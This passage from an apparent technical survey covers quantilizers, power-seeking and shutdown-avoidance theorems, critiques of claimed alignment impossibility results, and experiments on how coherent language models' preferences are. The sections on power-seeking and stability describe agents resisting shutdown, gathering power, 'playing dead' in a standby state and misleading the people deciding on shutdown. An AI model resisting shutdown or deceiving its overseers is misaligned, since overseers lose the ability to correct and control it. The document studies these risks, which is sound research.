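Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that is unlikely to choose extreme options. It starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human trader might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the trader. As *q* approaches 0, it comes to choose the best action that the trader might ever take.

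| Plan | Profit | Human trader | Maximizer | Satisficer, threshold 7 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick shares carefully | 8 | 9.9999% | 0% | 50% | 99.99% |
| Crash the market | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 100% | 50% | 0.01% |

The best 1% of the trader's distribution contains the entire one-in-a-million probability of a crash, and the rest of that 1% is careful picking. Sampling only from that 1% divides the probability of a crash by 0.01, raising it to one in ten thousand.

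The same calculation gives a general guarantee, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out formally. Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. If *a* is well inside the best fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/*q*. If it lies across the cutoff, Q(a) is no more than that, and if it is below the cutoff, Q(a) is 0. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/*q*. Now let c(a) be the harm that *a* does, which must not be negative. Then

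Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. The designers don't have to know what harms are possible, because the inequality holds for any *c*, but they do have to believe that the trusted distribution rarely causes harm.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. If an agent may take each action at most 1/*q* times as often as the trader does, its best strategy is the quantilizer's, which is to take the top-ranked action as often as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

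The limit applies to good results too. If a human researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing down a cure for cancer, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. A smaller *q* would allow a higher chance of exceptional results, but at *q* = 0.000001 the guarantee no longer rules out the trading AI crashing the market every time.

### Weak points of the guarantee

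This limit depends on the trusted distribution. If engineers train a model to imitate traders and it gives crashes a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the limit on the probability of a crash for *q* = 0.01 rises from 0.01% to 10%. People's ordinary actions may also be more dangerous when a powerful AI performs them.

Carey points out that the guarantee can fail if the utility function leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of a trader's actions each bring the public an unmeasured benefit of 1,000, and the other half each do unmeasured harm of 1,000. The trader does no net harm on average. But if the harmful half is more profitable, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only from that half and does harm of 1,000 every time. If unmeasured benefits can be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

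Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human games and did better at the true task than the reward maximizers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the one game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

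Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If each of 10,000 independent decisions carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with 1% for the human trader. The risk can be greater still if a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it requires three, and the trader takes each with a probability of 1%, so the chance of taking all three is one in a million. A quantilizer that applies *q* = 0.01 separately at each step may take all three with certainty. Applying it once to whole plans restores the limit of one in ten thousand, but then the agent can't use what it learns along the way unless the plan already allows for it.

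A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer. If handing the job to a maximizer is very rare in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well it expects the maximizer to perform. This is less reassuring if the quantilizer imitates programmers, who write optimization software as part of their job.

### Why most goals favour survival

The usual reasons for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown and gather resources might not apply to satisficers and quantilizers, depending on what those reasons are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first formal theory of these tendencies by counting the goals that favour them.

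The power-seeking theorems concern an agent that moves between finitely many states and gets a reward in each. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the highest reward in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so surviving is best under most of the assignments.

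The general theorem also defines "most" by comparing all the ways of assigning a given reward function's rewards to different states. If one set of places where the agent could end up contains a copy of another, at least as many of these assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore tends not to end up in any given state that it cannot leave. Models of AI agents usually represent shutdown as such a state, so most reward functions, in this sense, favour avoiding shutdown.

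Turner and colleagues define "power" as how well an agent can do on average across a range of possible goals. Shutdown leaves an agent with very little power because it leaves no choices. The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can observe its whole environment. Turner and colleagues caution that it does not prove that real AI systems will seek power.

### Which non-maximizers do the theorems cover?

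*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the power-seeking results depend on whether changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another, and do not require the agent to behave optimally. Suppose each goal that makes the agent choose A over B can be rearranged into *n* different goals that make it choose B over A, and that different starting goals never yield the same rearranged goal. Then at least *n* times as many goals favour B as favour A.

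The table below shows how several rules behave in the Pac-Man example. Its quantilizer has *q* = 2/3 and starts from a uniform distribution over the three outcomes.

| Rule | Goals that make survival likelier | Ties | Goals that make death likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Minimize utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
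| Quantilize | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Even an agent that tries to get the lowest possible utility tends to survive. The last column is the same for every rule because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, and the six goals, taken together, treat all three outcomes alike.

The theorem applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, so giving up maximization is not enough to avoid the result. Besides the rules in the table, Turner and Tadepalli list one that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and one that chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility.

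A quantilizer can avoid the power-seeking result if its trusted distribution does not treat all outcomes alike. Suppose the people it imitates accept shutdown 99.9% of the time. With *q* = 0.01, it will resist at most 10% of the time, however its utilities are rearranged. Because this limit comes from the trusted distribution, it is only as reliable as the designers' knowledge of how people would behave in the agent's position. The theorems also don't cover agents trained to choose the length of their lives at random, because their choices depend on length as well as utility.

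A designer could also build an agent that nobody can redirect, such as one that always shuts down whatever its goal, but people want AI that they can direct to many different tasks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items can make it leave. A better algorithm stays in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leaves if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so will produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

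### Goals that fit the training data

Developers train agents to behave well rather than choosing their goals by shuffling rewards, and this training should rule out many bad goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether trained agents still tend to avoid shutdown.

A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for it. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and ran to the end.

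Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random, with each equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which ends the episode with a single reward, or continue to states that it can visit repeatedly. Suppose that shutting down gives a reward of 5, and that continuing leads to a state that gives 0.2 per step, with each step counting 90% as much as the one before. Staying in that state forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.2 and staying is worth 50, so the agent continues.

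The swapped goal is also compatible with training, because the swap changes only states that the agent never saw. If there are *n* such states that it can revisit often enough, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* different goals that favour continuing. So, leaving ties aside, the share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least

n/(n + 1)

The share is at least half with one such state and at least 99% with 99. A more patient agent gives more weight to later visits, so more states qualify. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, so this proof does not cover satisficers or quantilizers.

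### Are those goals equally likely?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. If you came across an unattended albino snake, you could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Even if you had never been in this situation, the number of bad options would hardly affect the chance that you would walk away, because you have learned what stealing and cruelty are. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent could learn nothing about albino snakes from its experience with goats and garden snakes. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, though imperfectly. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may therefore honour an unfamiliar one.

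Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if we swapped those numbers, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements of the values that favour crime, but it doesn't make crime more likely.

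Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Suppose the agent could stay forever in any of 9 ordinary states or 90 Dreamland states. By the same counting, at least ten times as many goals favour Dreamland as favour staying in the ordinary world. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad finds it plausible that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can't infer much from the number of states outside shutdown either.

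Even if the theorems show that agents will keep their options open, they don't show that agents will disempower humanity. As Turner and colleagues define power-seeking, even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

A defender of the theorems can reply that they don't need goals to be exactly equally likely. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is *w* times as likely as each of the *n* goals paired with it. The share that avoids shutdown is then at least *n*/(*n* + *w*). If *n* is 99, this is 91% when *w* is 10 and 9% when *w* is 1,000. So the conclusion can hold even if training makes goals that favour shutdown somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on *n* and *w*. Nobody knows either number, and Dreamland shows that *n* changes with how we describe the world.

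Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others because designers try to specify good ones, but they argue that it may still be hard to specify goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. CoinRun supports their argument to the extent that training there left the agent's goal open. Thorstad answers that such examples come from simple systems, and that broader training narrows the ways goals can go wrong.

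The defender's best example may be an agent that can actually prevent its shutdown. Developers can train an agent on many ordinary shutdown requests, but training it in situations where resistance might succeed would be risky. Thorstad agrees that too little experience with shutdown requests is a reasonable worry, but points out that this is a claim about actual training and that the theorem does nothing to support it.

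### Small changes to a safe agent's situation

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns situations from which the agent cannot return to anything it saw in training. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) instead start with an agent known to shut down and ask what happens when its situation changes slightly.

One of their results covers agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that every policy whose expected reward is within some margin of the best possible reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin will reach shutdown in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, as long as it does not "play dead". Two environments count as similar if their rewards and the effects of actions are similar, even if they have different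 numbers of states. The agent doesn't have to find the best policy, but designers do have to know what it is optimizing.

An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. For example, suppose a small change to the environment adds a standby mode with almost the same reward as being off. A nearly optimal agent may then enter standby instead and never shut down. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change can have this effect.

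Another result can apply to non-maximizers because it does not assume that the agent optimizes anything. It treats a language model as a fixed rule that turns a numerical representation of a text into probabilities for the next word. If small changes to the text can change those probabilities only by a limited amount, then the chance of not shutting down can rise only at a limited rate as the text changes. Developers could in principle use this to estimate how much less safe a model will be with real users than in tests, provided that the users' inputs are similar enough to the test inputs.

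Both results count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it first resists for a while or misleads the people deciding whether to switch it off. To exclude this, the designers would have to define shutdown more strictly, for instance by requiring it within five minutes.

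## Claims that alignment is impossible in general

The theorems about shutdown and power-seeking apply to agents that meet particular conditions. Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from mathematics, that nobody can verify, train or even define a safe AI in general. Many of the theorems they start from are sound, but it often doesn't follow that all safety work will fail.

### Rice's theorem

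In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Never giving harmful advice is an example of such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being less than a page long, which are often easy to check.

The proof extends the argument behind Nayebi's result that no algorithm can check every agent for misbehaviour. Suppose that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. Take any program A and build a program B that runs A first and, if A ever stops, then answers as some safe program would. B is safe exactly when A stops, so a perfect safety checker would also solve Turing's problem. (If never answering counts as safe, the same argument works with an unsafe program in place of the safe one.)

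Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this result but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers can instead start with parts they have proved safe and combine them in ways they have proved preserve safety. For example, a judge program could check each of a model's outputs and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish running, every output will satisfy the judge.

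Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want. Another problem is that an agent that keeps calling a language model until a task is done may never stop, even though the model uses a fixed amount of computation to produce each word. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of steps. A judge that evaluates one output at a time could also miss harm that results from a series of outputs that each look harmless.

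Engineers already prove that particular programs have certain properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, and that Claude has now written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs need a precise statement of what the program must do, and nobody has one for a property like "does not manipulate its users".

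### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. The paper grants that one can in principle check a single finite system by exhaustive search, though this may take impossibly long. But an AI might rewrite itself after the check. For a broad class of rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite will change its safety status. This result again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping the same status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe.

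A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every question with some number. The rewriting rule depends on the program's answer to question 0. If that answer is even, the rule adds 2 to all the program's answers. Otherwise, it produces a program that never answers anything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that starts by answering 0 to everything will next answer 2, then 4, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but we can easily prove that every version is safe. Although no algorithm can predict correctly for every starting program, the designer chooses the starting program. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that designers can avoid the theorem by allowing only certain kinds of modification, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve itself.

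The paper makes a similar argument against having one AI supervise another. It argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In proof-carrying code, the AI has to supply a proof that its next action is safe, and a small fixed program checks the proof. The drawback is that the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

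Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any verifier that approves systems for behaving well on finitely many inputs would approve some system that misbehaves on all the others. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But the proof covers only verifiers that judge a system by its outputs, not those that inspect its code. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "print 0" knows what it will do on every input.

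### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts from reasonable premises. Capable systems can behave in many ways. The more damage a system could do, the less error society will tolerate, and a system that could cause a catastrophe should be safe on every input, not just on average. From these premises, Yao argues that as AI improves, the tolerable error rate falls toward zero and checking that a system meets it becomes intractable.

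The proof turns a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables into a policy. The policy acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs. No known method can check this quickly for every large formula, but some formulas are easy to check. For example, a policy built from "it is raining or it is not raining" is obviously always safe. The proof shows that some policies are hard to check, but not that designers have to use them.

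Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a powerful AI will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a policy that is safe on its worst input, but the complexity result is about the worst policy, and designers have some choice over which policy they build. The defence works better against developers who train a huge neural network first and try to verify it afterwards.

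Yao also claims that the result covers error rates that matter in practice, such as one in a billion. But the proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2^*m*, which is less than one in a billion if *m* is 30 or more. If *m* is 29 or less, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can test them all. For larger *m*, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a billion is unsafe, though this would offer little assurance if someone were searching for the unsafe ones.

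Another of the paper's theorems is that robustly safe networks take up zero volume in the space of possible network weights, so training will almost never find one. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change to the weights can always push a network's safety margin below the required level. But it also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the weights, so if a network's margin is 0.3 and the required level is 0.1, all sufficiently similar networks are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser safety threshold. Safe policies may well be rare, but training can find rare networks, such as those that play good chess.

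Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can make safe. This is false if the list includes replacing the policy with one that refuses every request, which is safe but useless. A correct version of the theorem would have to require that the techniques preserve usefulness, and define what that means.

The paper's informal argument is that we use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for good behaviour, yet we would need such a list to produce training examples that cover every rule. This is a fair objection to the claim that examples alone guarantee safety. But machine learning is useful largely because trained systems can often handle cases their examples didn't cover, so the argument doesn't show how often such a system will fail.

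### Universal approximators

A class of neural networks is a universal approximator if its members can come as close as we like to any continuous function. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that this ability makes safety impossible. Yao claims that typical functions are full of points where a tiny change in the input has a drastic effect, and that real tasks require functions like these. The evidence is that researchers keep finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to cause a network to make mistakes. Useful networks must be able to represent such functions, so Yao concludes that every useful network is full of catastrophic failures.

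The last step doesn't follow, because a class of networks can represent functions that a given network in the class doesn't compute. The paper's claim about typical functions is also doubtful. It relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney, but Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has singularities only along curves, where it folds, and at isolated points on those curves.

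The paper's numbers depend on what it counts as a catastrophe. Many networks use ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Yao counts the boundary at 0 as catastrophic, even though the output only rises from 0 to 0.001 when the input rises from −0.001 to 0.001. By this standard, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters. A single neuron is some 35,000 times too complex, so every network counts as unsafe and the standard can't help us identify the dangerous ones.

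Yao concedes that the predicted failures often stay hidden because ordinary inputs rarely trigger them, though adversaries can find them easily. Adversarial examples support this weaker claim.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication alignment requires. In the model, *N* agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on *M* objectives, each of which gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of each value very probably differ by at most ε. They are rational and cooperative, and at first have unlimited computing power, so Nayebi reasons that anything too costly for them will be too costly in practice. The main lower bound is that, for some objectives, the number of bits they exchange must grow at least in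 proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose an objective's value depends on a number that only a robot, Rob, knows. The number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and Alice must estimate it to within 0.01 at least 90% of the time. Each possible message leads her to one estimate, which is within 0.01 of every number in a stretch 0.02 wide. Covering 90% of the range takes at least 23 such stretches, so Rob needs 23 different messages, or 5 bits.

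If each objective depends on a separate secret, 1,000 objectives take about 5,000 bits, about as much as a paragraph of text. The bound is therefore a barrier only if there are enormously many unrelated objectives, such as one for every state of a complex environment.

The *N*² comes from adding up the bits needed for every pair of agents, which assumes that one message can never help two pairs. In the proof's example, each agent has a secret number and the objective depends on their sum. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, so at 5 bits each they would need almost 25,000 bits. But if everyone sends a rounded number to a coordinator, who sends back the total, 198 messages of 14 bits are enough, or 2,772 bits. The example shows that the communication needed rises with the number of agents, but not with its square.

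Nayebi also gives a procedure for reaching agreement, but the resources it needs grow with the number of possible states. A task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. Nayebi later proved lower bounds that also grow with the number of states, under further assumptions about how the agents communicate.

For agents with limited computing power, the paper gives an example in which the upper limit on the resources one procedure might need is a number about 26 billion digits long. The example has only one possible state, so agents who can evaluate the objective in that state agree before exchanging any messages.

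Nayebi advises aligning AI systems on a small number of objectives, limiting the range of situations they must handle, and looking for structure that lets each message settle many cases. Nayebi's corrigible design, which has five goals, follows the first suggestion. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show that human values resemble its worst case, in which the objectives have nothing in common. Human objectives can overlap. For example, an AI that learns that someone hates being lied to has learned something relevant to thousands of tasks.

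### Population ethics and uncertain objectives

Even with unlimited communication, people's values may conflict with one another. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discusses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. One of them leads to a circle like this:

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people with welfare 100 |
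| 2 | The same people with welfare 101, plus a million others with welfare 1 |
| 3 | 1,001,000 people with welfare 2 |
| 4 | 1,001,000 people with welfare 3 |

- World 2 is at least as good as World 1, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living.
- World 3 is at least as good as World 2, because welfare is equal and almost everyone gains. (The condition is that this holds if the added group is large enough, and we can suppose that a million is.)
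- World 4 is better than World 3, because everyone is better off.
- World 1 is at least as good as World 4, because some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. (We can suppose that World 1 is such a population.)

No ranking satisfies all four conditions. Eckersley argues that learning values from people won't help, since people's judgments about pairs of worlds can form the same cycle. Designers could reject one condition, but people disagree about which one to reject. Eckersley therefore proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should treat some comparisons as uncertain, either by giving them probabilities or by having what Thornley would call a preferential gap.

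Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons must be uncertain. If a system accepts the first three, transitivity implies that World 4 is better than World 1, so the fourth cannot be uncertain.

This solution also weakens the conditions. The circular ranking depends on transitivity but not on completeness, so a system that fully accepted all four conditions would contradict itself even if it left other pairs of worlds unranked. Eckersley's proposal requires only that the system not rank World 4 above World 1. The system still has to decide what to do. It could ask a person, do nothing, choose at random or look for a better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

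Many AI systems never have to choose between populations, so designers may be able to restrict the domain, as they do with median voting. But Eckersley points out that software for allocating medical care already trades off the length, quality and number of people's lives.

### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all these conditions:

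- It works for any set of individual rankings and uses no other information.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence).
- There is no dictator.

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, so its ranking is always complete and transitive. If majority preferences form a cycle, as they can when there is no Condorcet winner, no set of scores can agree with all the majorities.

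Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) describe two related results in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. Qiu proved a version of Arrow's theorem for systems that learn from a limited sample of preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a simple type of reward model can give a higher score to an answer that is worse in every respect.

Independence is the easiest condition to drop in a training method. Suppose each answer gets 2 points for every first place and 1 for every second place. Three people rank the answers a-b-c and two rank them b-c-a, so b beats a by 7 points to 6. If those two change their ranking to b-a-c, a wins by 8 to 7, although everyone still ranks a and b in the same order as before. This scoring method always produces a consistent ranking, but the developers' choice of which other answers to include can affect the result.

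Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so developers can avoid it by asking people how strongly they prefer each answer and averaging the scores. Eckersley notes that AI systems may not be bound by Arrow's assumption that we can't compare different people's preferences. But developers then have to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate their scores to pull the average toward the answer they want.

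A model that gives different users different answers doesn't need a single group ranking, though this won't work for decisions that affect everyone. Developers who hire people to apply the company's own guidelines have in effect made the company the dictator. There is little reason to give up the condition about unanimous preferences, but Hollender and Kraiczy's result suggests that developers may do so by accident.

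### Every system or one design

By Rice's theorem, every safety checker fails on some program. No product can therefore correctly certify every AI model a customer might submit, but the theorem doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. To use the theorem against a proposed design, a critic has to show that the design is one of the cases where checking fails. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a deployed system ever falls into the gap its verifier leaves is an empirical question, which can't be settled by a theorem about all systems.

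By contrast, the conclusion of Thornley's First Theorem holds for every agent that meets its six premises. If a designer finds that a proposed agent meets them and prefers running to shutting down, the designer knows that the agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed when it loses nothing by doing so. A critic could make a worst-case theorem similarly useful by adding a premise about how developers work, for example that their training methods give them no control over how hard the resulting network is to verify. Researchers could then test that premise by experiment.

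## What experiments show about the preferences of trained models

Researchers have begun to test whether trained models meet the premises of these theorems. In some experiments, they ask language models to choose between outcomes and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. In others, they tell a model to stop partway through a task.

### Fitting utility functions to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

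They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, *x* should win 84% of the time. To test the fit, the researchers checked whether utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

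To score transitivity, they drew sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices would form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the estimate was below 1%. They measured completeness by decisiveness, or how far a model's answers were from an even split, and this also rose with scale.

The models also compared lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For more capable models, the utility of a lottery fitted from these choices was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This suggests that more capable models came closer to satisfying independence and continuity. The trends fit the prediction that optimization makes agents more coherent, although all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

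The completeness score is the least informative of these for the design of shutdownable agents, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will choose something even if it has a preferential gap. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It reliably chose the money when the offer was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. But the model could instead have a preferential gap that would remain if the offer rose slightly and disappear by $10,000. An offer of $3,100 would be a better test, because if GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, and its preferences were transitive, it would have a gap.

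### Neutral answers and changes of wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries using two answer scales. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale included that option.

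Khan and colleagues calculated their scores differently, so this is not an exact replication, but it does show that a forced choice can produce a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed to decline. The neutral answer doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, and a model may also have learned in training that this is the acceptable answer.

Small changes in format can matter too. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the possible answers in an opinion survey, or asked for a number instead of words, models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o were similar across seven languages, with typing errors in the questions, and after long passages of unrelated code. They averaged over both orders of the options in each question, which makes the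 utilities more stable but can hide inconsistency.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs came in sets of seven, each violating a different moral principle, and the researchers read the models' choice probabilities from the first word of the answer. A set passed the easiest test if some ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer for every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. If a coin toss had decided the likelier answer for each of the 21 pairs in a set, only about one set in 400 would have passed, so the choices were much more consistent than chance would produce. But only 8 sets passed when the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time.

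Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, Grok ranked a violation of care as the worst of seven wrongs before the reversal and as the second mildest after it. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. No individual set had produced the averaged ranking.

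Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 95% of the time when *x* comes first and 15% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like a mild preference for *x*, although the model's choice depends almost entirely on the order. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that always picks the first option as indifferent, which improves their predictions. But this interpretation assumes that the order effect obscures an underlying ranking. The models in Wasson and colleagues' study had to answer without reasoning first, and might have been more consistent otherwise.

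### One ranking or several?

Order and wording don't explain all the inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared answers within a fixed order and wording, and still found patterns that random noise around one ranking could not produce. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single noisy ranking implies that it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models they tested violated this condition too often for chance to explain. (A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would violate it without having circular preferences, so this is a stricter test than transitivity.)

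Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. They suggest that models pick up incompatible values from the many people who wrote their training data. Such a model would work like a random dictatorship, with a randomly drawn ranking deciding each answer. Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea, since a mixture of rankings could fit only 13 of their 60 sets. Their test required the mixture to account for all the probabilities in a set, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for some random answers and asked which statistical model predicted best.

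If the mixture theory is right, a model that draws a new ranking for every decision may undo its own work, like the taxi agent. But a model that draws one ranking at the start of a long task and keeps to it could satisfy the axioms throughout that task, even if its answers in separate conversations look incoherent.

### Better versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether improving an outcome makes a model more likely to choose it. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed the test for a given outcome and alternative if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

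On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models could tell which versions were better, since they picked the more attractive one about 97% of the time when comparing two versions directly. Coherence did not simply rise with size:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
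| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
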